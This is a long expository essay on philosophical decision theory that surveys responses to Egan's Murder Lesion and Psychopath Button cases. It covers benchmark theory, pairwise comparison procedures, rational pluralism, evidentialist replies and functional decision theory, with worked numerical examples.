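Babylon is never better than the other cities and is usually far worse. But if you go there, Death has almost certainly predicted it, and in that case no other choice would have been better. Babylon therefore scores 0, against about −266 for Aleppo and −366 for Damascus. Wedgwood's rule excludes Babylon as too foolish to consider. But if Babylon were worth slightly more than −1 when Death predicts it, the rule would no longer apply, and Babylon would become the only rational option.

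Wedgwood is less troubled when a *serious* option changes the ranking of two others. Choosing among three options is a different situation from choosing between two of them, and nobody is in both at once. If rational choice consists in comparing an option with its actual alternatives, we should expect the ranking to depend somewhat on those alternatives. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Babylon should win.

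### Two kinds of news

Gallow reaches a similar theory by distinguishing two kinds of news an act can bring. You can learn from it that the world has already provided good things, or that you are in a position to bring good things about. He thinks EDT is wrong to count the first kind of news in favor of an act, and CDT is wrong not to count the second.

Podgorski discusses an example in which EDT and Gallow's theory disagree. If a predictor expected you to take box A, she put $10,000 in it. If she expected you to take box B, she put $1,000 in it and paid $1,000,000 into your bank account yesterday. EDT recommends box B because people who take it are richer. But the million is yours whichever box you take, so choosing B gains you only $1,000, while choosing A gains you $10,000. Gallow's theory recommends box A. Podgorski reports that Bassett (2015), in *A critique of benchmark theory*, considers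 a case with the same structure and thinks that either choice is rational.

Gallow compares two acts by supposing that you perform each in turn and asking how much better it would do than the other. For Mary, shooting gets −16.7 and holding fire gets −7.9, so she should hold fire. These are the same figures that measured her two possible regrets. They are also twice Wedgwood's scores, because the average of two values lies halfway between them. Gallow's theory and the benchmark theory therefore always agree when there are only two options, provided the benchmark is the average.

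Neither theory uses Mary's current credence that she will shoot. Gallow thinks this is an advantage and illustrates it with two trips. In the first, Death is waiting in Aleppo or Damascus. If you go to Aleppo, the probability that he is there is 0.6, and if you go to Damascus, the probability that he is there is 0.9. The decision is self-frustrating, because choosing either city is evidence that you should have chosen the other. The second trip has the same probabilities, but a fairy godmother has left you a cake in the city where she expected you to go, so the decision is self-reinforcing. CDT's advice on both trips changes when your credence that you will go to Aleppo passes 0.8. Gallow's theory recommends Aleppo for the first trip and Damascus for the second, whatever your credence about where you will go.

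Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden discuss such choices in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2016). According to Gallow, they also conclude that the instability of CDT's advice counts against it, though he doesn't endorse their arguments. One of their cases, about three crates, is a problem for theories like Gallow's that compare options in pairs.

### Comparing options in pairs

David James Barnett's *Graded Ratifiability*, a manuscript that Gallow discusses, uses the same test for two options and applies it to every pair on a longer menu. On this rule, you should prefer one act to another just when you would prefer it in a choice between those two alone. The main problem is that your preferences can form a cycle. In Gallow's example, you choose one of three boxes, P, Q and R, and a predictor is right 80% of the time. She has put $50 in R if she expected you to take P, $150 in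 P if she expected Q, and $100 in Q if she expected R. The pairwise test favours P over Q by 115, Q over R by 80, and R over P by 15. You therefore prefer each box to one of the others, and Barnett's rule doesn't determine which is best.

Gallow breaks the circle by treating each pairwise result as a reason whose strength is the margin by which one option beats the other. You accept the strongest reasons first and reject any that would complete a circle with those already accepted. Here you reject the preference for R over P, so you should take P. Gallow adapted the procedure from a voting system designed by Nicolaus Tideman. Its advantage is that adding an exact duplicate of an option never changes how the others rank.

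But the procedure sometimes permits a dominated act. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) describes a case in which you point to one of two boxes and receive its contents. A predictor who wants to frustrate you has put $100 in the box she expected you not to point to. She is 90% reliable if you point with your right hand but only 50% reliable if you point with your left. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand. Wherever the money is, pointing to a given box with your right hand pays $5 more than pointing to it with your left. Yet people who use their right hand can expect $15, and people who use their left can expect $50. Gallow's procedure recommends the left hand, and both he and Spencer think this is correct. A follower of CDT may well think that using the left hand is the same mistake one-boxers make in Newcomb's problem.

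Podgorski proposes a tournament in which the pairwise test decides a match between each pair of options, and a further rule picks the winners from the results. One such rule selects the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group. In the Babylon case, Aleppo beats both other cities and wins outright. The theory's main weakness is that it is incomplete, since Podgorski lists four rules for picking winners and doesn't choose between them. All four depend only on which options beat which, so in Gallow's example they permit all three boxes, even though P beats Q by 115 and loses to R by only 15. Adding a new option can also change which options are permissible.

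Podgorski argues that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. He considers theories that give each act an overall score based on how the options look on the supposition that you perform each of them. He proves that if adding a third option never changes the ranking of the first two, the ranking of any two acts can depend only on how good each is on the supposition that you perform it, which is its EDT value. So any such theory that recommends two-boxing must sometimes let a third option change the ranking of the other two.

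### One standard or several?

Spencer defends rational pluralism, the view that different quantities make acts rational in different decisions. The usual view, which he calls rational monism, is that one quantity, such as CDT value or EDT value, makes acts rational in every decision.

Part of Spencer's case rests on a counterexample to the benchmark theory. You choose one of three shells, A, B or C, whose contents depend on which one a reliable predictor expected you to choose. If she expected A, then A holds $5 and the others are empty. If she expected B, then A is empty, B holds $9 and C holds $10. If she expected C, then A is empty, B holds $10 and C holds $9. Shell A scores 3.3 on the benchmark theory and the other two score 2.7, so the theory recommends A to everyone. Spencer thinks you should choose A only if you are already confident that you will.

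Spencer's deeper objection is that complicated formulas lack a rationale. If only good results ultimately matter, a monist should be able to explain why maximising a particular quantity makes an act rational. He finds it hard to imagine such an explanation for formulas that mix conditional credences with benchmarks or ratifiability.

His own rule is to use the best quantity that can guide you. He argues that CDT value is the best of the quantities that depend only on your credences and preferences, but that it can't guide you in an unstable decision like Paul's. Paul can't press on the grounds that pressing has the highest CDT value, because that stops being true once he supposes that he will press. He must then use some other quantity. Pluralism neatly explains why CDT seems right about Newcomb's problem and wrong about Paul, but it gives up the hope of a single formula, which was much of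 the appeal of decision theory.

### The evidentialist challenge

A supporter of EDT can agree with Egan about Mary and Paul without any of these theories, because EDT already recommends that they refrain. EDT's ranking of two acts also never depends on which other acts are available. The only cases that count against it are those like Susan's and Newcomb's.

*Egan and Agents* tries to remove that embarrassment by modifying EDT. Its test applies to features that you care about and that your act is evidence for but doesn't cause, such as whether the million is in the box. The test is whether EDT's advice would mislead you, supposing first that the feature is present and then that it is absent. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing costs you $1,000 either way. The paper's remedy is to pretend that the feature is equally likely whatever you do, and EDT then recommends two-boxing. The remedy doesn't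 apply to Paul's case, because refraining saves his life if he is a psychopath. The paper concedes that the test borrows an idea from CDT. The remedy also leaves EDT with two sets of credences, one for belief and one for choice.

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has his own counterexample to CDT. Death waits in Aleppo or Damascus as before, but for a small fee you can pick your city by tossing a coin whose result he can't predict. If escaping is worth 1,000, dying 0 and the fee 1, the coin is worth 499 and choosing either city yourself is worth almost nothing, since Death will be there. CDT never recommends the coin, because whatever your credences about where Death is, at least one city has a CDT value of 500 or more. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* offers a new account meant to handle both Newcomb's problem and examples of Ahmed's that support EDT.

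Ahmed (2010), however, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples add nothing to any existing case against CDT, so if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, they don't either. In *Push the Button* (2012), he argues that two-boxing and refraining from pushing the button can't both be right if rational preference is transitive (anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, restates this argument using two buttons that each kill all psychopaths.

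1. Pressing the Blue Button costs a small fee and is no evidence that you are a psychopath. If Paul is confident that he isn't one, he should prefer pressing it to doing nothing.
2. The Death's Head Button is free, but pressing it is strong evidence that you are a psychopath. If Paul had to press one of the two, the Death's Head Button would save him the fee whether or not he is a psychopath. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer must prefer it to the Blue Button.
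3. Now let Paul do any of the three things. By transitivity, he should prefer the Death's Head Button to doing nothing.
4. Take the Blue Button away. Removing an option that Paul had reason to reject can't make the Death's Head Button worse than doing nothing. But what remains is Egan's original case, so Paul should press.

Noonan accepts the reasoning and runs it backwards. He is sure that Paul shouldn't press, so he concludes that two-boxing is irrational as well.

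The best reply for someone who wants to keep both verdicts is to reject the move from two options to three. When Paul has to press a button, his choice affects only the fee, because if he is a psychopath he will die whichever one he presses. When he is free to do nothing, his choice also affects whether he survives. The Death's Head Button still has its advantage over the Blue Button, but that advantage no longer settles whether pressing the Death's Head Button is sensible.

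Spencer turns this thought into a proof that draws on Ahmed's paper. If you must choose an act that dominates all the others, as two-boxers believe, and you may sometimes choose a dominated act, as in the case of the left hand, then an act can be permissible on a long menu and impermissible on a shorter one. For example, the Blue Button could be the right choice among the three options but the wrong choice between the two buttons.

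The theories above use this freedom differently. Suppose the fee is 1 and Paul values success at 10 and death at −100, as before. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses the Death's Head Button and 0.05 otherwise. On the pairwise test, the Death's Head Button beats the Blue Button by 2, the Blue Button beats doing nothing by 7, and doing nothing beats the Death's Head Button by 84.5. Under Barnett's rule, Paul's preferences therefore form a cycle. Gallow's procedure drops the weakest preference and recommends the Blue Button, as EDT does. Wedgwood's rule discards the Blue Button because the Death's Head Button dominates it, and then recommends doing nothing. Podgorski's tournament permits all three options, so Paul may press the Death's Head Button as long as the Blue Button is also available.

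Gallow's answer seems the most sensible of these, but it has Paul pay a fee that gains him nothing whether or not he is a psychopath. Gallow accepts this because every option in such a case loses to some other, so losing to one can't disqualify an act. Ahmed can reply that a two-boxer who will pay that fee has given up the principle that made two-boxing look compulsory. The two-boxer still has the weaker principle that you should choose an act that dominates *every* alternative, which is enough for Newcomb's problem because it has only two options.

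## Does functional decision theory handle Egan's cases better?

The theories above are meant to keep two-boxing while respecting Egan's verdicts. Functional decision theory (FDT) instead recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does, and smoking in the Smoking Lesion, as CDT does. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who both work at MIRI, argue that people who follow FDT earn more than those who follow either rival. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's updateless decision theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

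### Intervening on the procedure

Under FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Their outputs are subjunctively dependent, which means they vary together because both reflect the same procedure, whether or not one causes the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other.

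Newcomb's predictor has a model of your decision procedure, so her prediction is like the display on the second calculator. If you imagine your procedure choosing both boxes, you should also imagine her predicting it and leaving the opaque box empty. Susan's lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning. FDT therefore holds her risk of cancer fixed, and she smokes. Writing *W* for a state of the world, the score for an act *A*, summing over every *W*, is:

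FDT value of *A* = Σ *c*(*W* | do(your procedure outputs *A*)) × *v*(*W* & *A*)

The "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means you suppose the output is *A* and change only what depends on it. In the matching formula for CDT, you suppose a change in the act itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction between predictors and lesions with a thought experiment in which a follower of CDT can make binding commitments. Before the predictor acts, she would commit to taking a single box, because the commitment makes the million more likely. She would refuse to commit to giving up smoking, even before any cancer spreads, because that commitment does nothing for her health. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's standards.

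Applying FDT therefore requires knowing why an act and an outcome are correlated. A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* imagines a malicious being that examines Susan as an embryo, works out whether she will smoke, and gives her the lesion if she will. Smoking and cancer are correlated as before, but the lesion now depends on a prediction of her choice, so under FDT she should abstain. Egan doesn't say how the lesion makes people shoot or how psychopathy makes them press buttons, and this omission causes most of the difficulty in applying FDT to Mary and Paul.

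FDT also lacks a general method for working out what would happen if a procedure gave a different output. A fixed procedure with fixed inputs has only one possible output, so the question is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out which things depend on a procedure perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Academic philosophers have been slow to take up the theory. One referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, who wrote the blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it.

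### The case against causal decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Egan for the point that CDT does better than EDT on the Smoking Lesion. Their arguments against CDT use other examples, including Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue you from the desert only if she can tell that you will pay her once you reach town. Once in town, followers of CDT or EDT would see no reason to pay, so she leaves them to die.

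This choice of examples reflects a difference in outlook. The LessWrong post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* notes that Newcomb's problem originally motivated CDT, whereas people on LessWrong and at MIRI count it against the theory. Among them, the Smoking Lesion has been the more popular argument for CDT, though the post expresses doubt that it is a good one.

Soares and Levinstein rely on unstable cases other than Egan's. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death announces that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000. Death is a perfect predictor and chose his destination yesterday. If you start out 90% confident that you will stay, CDT values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. You then lean more towards fleeing, and deliberation settles when you are 50.05% confident that you will stay.

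In one version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether you will stay in Damascus or pay a dollar to flee to Aleppo, and waits for you there. If you deliberate using CDT, you end up slightly less than 50% confident that you will flee, and at that point both options look equally good. "Cheating Death in Damascus" assumes that you then decide by flipping a mental coin with that bias, because your credences about your own acts should match how often you perform them. Death can predict the coin's outcome too, so followers of CDT pay to flee almost half the time and die anyway. Under FDT, Death's destination depends on your decision procedure, so fleeing only means dying a dollar poorer, and you stay. Joyce could reply that CDT also permits you to stay, since it rates both options equally.

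In Ahmed's unpredictable coin case, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls Random Coin, FDT recommends buying the coin because it gives you an even chance of survival, while choosing either city without it means certain death. But a later draft of the paper concedes that some other version of CDT might also recommend the coin. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT against the example by examining the case's two unusual features, Death's predictive power and the costly randomising device.

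The draft's more general argument uses a case called Death on Olympus. You can go to Aleppo or Damascus for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Survival is worth $1,000. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

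Both cities dominate Olympus, so every standard version of CDT rules out climbing it. A follower of CDT goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. FDT and EDT recommend climbing, which yields 500.

The draft treats this verdict as relatively uncontroversial, but a two-boxer has little reason to accept it. If Death is on Olympus, the climber would have done better by 500 in either city, and two-boxers make the same complaint about one-boxing. Egan's verdicts don't settle the matter either, since Gallow's pairwise test agrees with Egan about Mary and Paul but favors Aleppo over Olympus by 501.

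FDT agrees with EDT in all of these cases, so the draft needs another example to separate them. An honest, accurate predictor knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. She writes to you only if you have no termites and will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter, or you have termites and won't pay. Once you have the letter, paying would be strong evidence that you have no termites, so EDT recommends it. FDT recommends refusing, because your decision procedure affects whether you get the letter but not whether you have termites.

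Soares and Levinstein prefer this example to the Smoking Lesion, partly because the Smoking Lesion requires people to be unsure of their own desires. Like Egan's lesion case, it also faces the "tickle defence", which appeals to what people can learn about themselves by introspection.

### The Psychopath Button

*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses Paul's case to explain FDT, not to refute CDT. Contrary to Egan, the draft accepts that Joyce's version of CDT gets the case nearly right, since Paul ends his deliberation almost sure that he won't press the button. The remaining flaw is the small probability that he will.

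The draft acknowledges that FDT can model the case in several ways. On its preferred reading, being a psychopath is a matter of how you would act in various circumstances, which your decision procedure determines. If Paul's procedure outputs "press", he is the kind of person who kills in such circumstances, so he is a psychopath and the button kills him. He can't *cause* himself to be a psychopath, and he may have been born one, but whether he is one still depends on what his procedure outputs. With the earlier figures, pressing scores −89, as it does under EDT, so Paul refrains without having to find an equilibrium or check whether his choice is ratifiable.

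This reasoning, though appealing, assumes that one decision reveals a great deal about a person. The draft's defence is that someone who would press here would do similar things in similar circumstances. That is plausible if Paul would press out of callousness, but less so if he would press because of an unusual argument in decision theory, since he might be gentle in every other respect.

Commenters in the LessWrong thread *how would logical decision theories address the psychopath* raise the same difficulty. One asks what connects psychopathy with pressing. If psychopathy impairs reasoning, Paul may be unable to reach the right conclusion, and it is unclear what it means to ask what he should decide. If psychopathy leads people to press in some other way, such as through their values, then pressing *because of an argument* need not be evidence of psychopathy, even if most people who press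 are psychopaths.

Another commenter estimates the probabilities and payoffs. About 1% of people are psychopaths, and someone as reflective as Paul is less likely than average to be one, perhaps 0.2%. Willingness to press might raise that to 2%. If death is 100 times as bad as success is good, pressing is then worth about 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100, or −1, which is too close to zero to settle whether Paul should press. But Egan says that Paul is quite confident that only a psychopath would press, so Paul's credence that he is a psychopath, given that he presses, should be far above 2%.

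A third commenter suggests a button that kills everyone who would press it if they had the chance. Under FDT, you shouldn't press it. This is a cleaner test of FDT because each person's fate depends directly on the output of their own decision procedure, and the case doesn't require a definition of psychopathy.

That question matters for Egan's button. A footnote in *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows a second reading, on which psychopathy bypasses a person's reasoning and partly controls their actions directly. FDT then treats psychopathy like a lesion. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath stays at 0.05 whatever his procedure outputs, so pressing is worth up to 4.5 and FDT recommends it.

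FDT can still favour refraining if Paul doesn't know which reading is right. The general form of the draft's formula averages over accounts of what depends on what, weighted by the agent's credence in each. Since pressing scores −89 on the first reading and at most 4.5 on the second, Paul should refrain if his credence in the first is above about 0.05. Few people would be more than 95% sure that psychopathy has nothing to do with how a person makes decisions.

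### The Murder Lesion

Mary's case is harder for FDT because a lesion is not a disposition to decide in certain ways. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls it an alleged counterexample to the theory and analyses it with Joyce's figures, in which 20% of people have the lesion, hitting is worth 10 and missing −30.

The draft rejects the obvious model, in which the lesion changes the output of Mary's decision procedure and that output determines whether she shoots. Its reason is that FDT is a fixed function. Given the same beliefs and values, it yields the same output in a damaged brain as in a healthy one, just as a lesion can't change the sum of two numbers. If the lesion makes people more likely to shoot, it must do so by bypassing FDT.

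The draft describes one such route. Everyone has one of two hard-wired algorithms, one that tends towards shooting and one that tends towards holding fire, and the lesion affects which of them a person has. With probability *y*, the algorithm acts automatically and ignores FDT. Otherwise, it does whatever FDT recommends. FDT's advice makes no difference in the automatic cases, so only the others count:

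Value added by recommending shooting = (1 − *y*) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2*y*

Recommending that people hold fire adds 0. So whenever FDT has any influence, it recommends shooting, which Egan calls irrational. The second bracket contains the same sum that made shooting attractive to a follower of CDT before she began to deliberate. In Joyce's account, she then reaches a tie and may either shoot or hold fire. FDT requires her to shoot, so its advice is further from Egan's verdict than Joyce's is.

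The draft defends FDT by arguing that it should be judged only on what it controls. For example, suppose *y* is 0.9 and the shooting algorithm is present in eight out of nine people with the lesion and one out of nine people without it.

| | FDT recommends holding fire | FDT recommends shooting |
|---|---|---|
| People with the lesion who shoot | 80% | 90% |
| People without the lesion who shoot | 10% | 20% |
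| Average result for everyone | −4 | −3.8 |

FDT's recommendation to shoot makes the whole population slightly better off, even though people who shoot then average about −11.2 and everyone else gets 0. The automatic shooters lower that average. Those who shoot on FDT's advice average 2, because only 20% of them have the lesion.

This is a good defence of shooting in the case the draft describes, but that case is no longer quite Egan's. Egan stipulates that Mary would probably miss, given that she shoots. If she knows that her own reasoning is in control, this isn't true, because she would hit four times out of five. She also learns nothing about the lesion by concluding that she should shoot. The model therefore removes the instability that made the case difficult, and a follower of CDT who accepted the same description would shoot too.

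If Mary can't tell whether her reasoning is in control, her shooting is still evidence that her aim is bad. FDT requires her to disregard that evidence, just as CDT requires Susan to disregard what smoking indicates about her risk of cancer. Someone who shares Egan's intuition will object that the cases differ, because Mary's shot itself is likely to cause the harm.

The result also depends on reasoning being in control equally often in people with and without the lesion. If it is in control more than four-thirds as often in those with the lesion as in those without it, too many of those who follow the advice to shoot will miss, and FDT recommends not shooting. The draft accepts that other ways of filling in the story may have different correct answers, but then FDT has no verdict on the Murder Lesion as Egan and Joyce tell it.

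The draft also uses the case to criticise CDT. It claims that followers of CDT will shoot 25% of the time, however strong the correlation between shooting and the lesion, and that they average −7.5 when the correlation is nearly perfect. But the 25% is Mary's equilibrium credence that she has the lesion. Her credence that she will shoot is 9/28, or about 32%, in Joyce's figures, and approaches 25% as the correlation becomes perfect. The average also can't be −7.5 if 20% of people have the lesion, because it would be no lower than −6 even if everyone with the lesion shot and missed.

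The draft objects that followers of CDT predictably do worse than people who never shoot, and a smaller loss would be enough to support that objection. But the draft excuses FDT when shooters do worse on average, on the grounds that the cause is outside the theory's control. A follower of CDT can say the same about the lesion. A fair comparison must assume the same mechanism for both theories, and under the draft's own mechanism they recommend the same choice.

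### Using what you know about yourself

The comment on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* that drew on epidemiology proposes a different remedy. The commenter thinks CDT goes wrong by "leaving info on the table", because how you naturally act is evidence about what your acts will do. On this view, CDT should use that information, as epidemiologists do when they estimate the "effect of treatment on the treated". The commenter also thinks EDT fails to represent common causes, and gets the right answer only because this happens to do no harm with these numbers.

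With Joyce's figures, the proposal gives sensible advice to anyone who knows her natural tendency. Natural shooters should not shoot, and natural non-shooters should. But in Egan's case the evidence comes from Mary's final choice, and if she treats that choice as her natural tendency, the advice keeps reversing as before.

FDT also takes a known tendency into account. In the worked example, if Mary learned that she has the shooting algorithm, her credence that she has the lesion would rise from 0.2 to 2/3, and FDT would then recommend not shooting.
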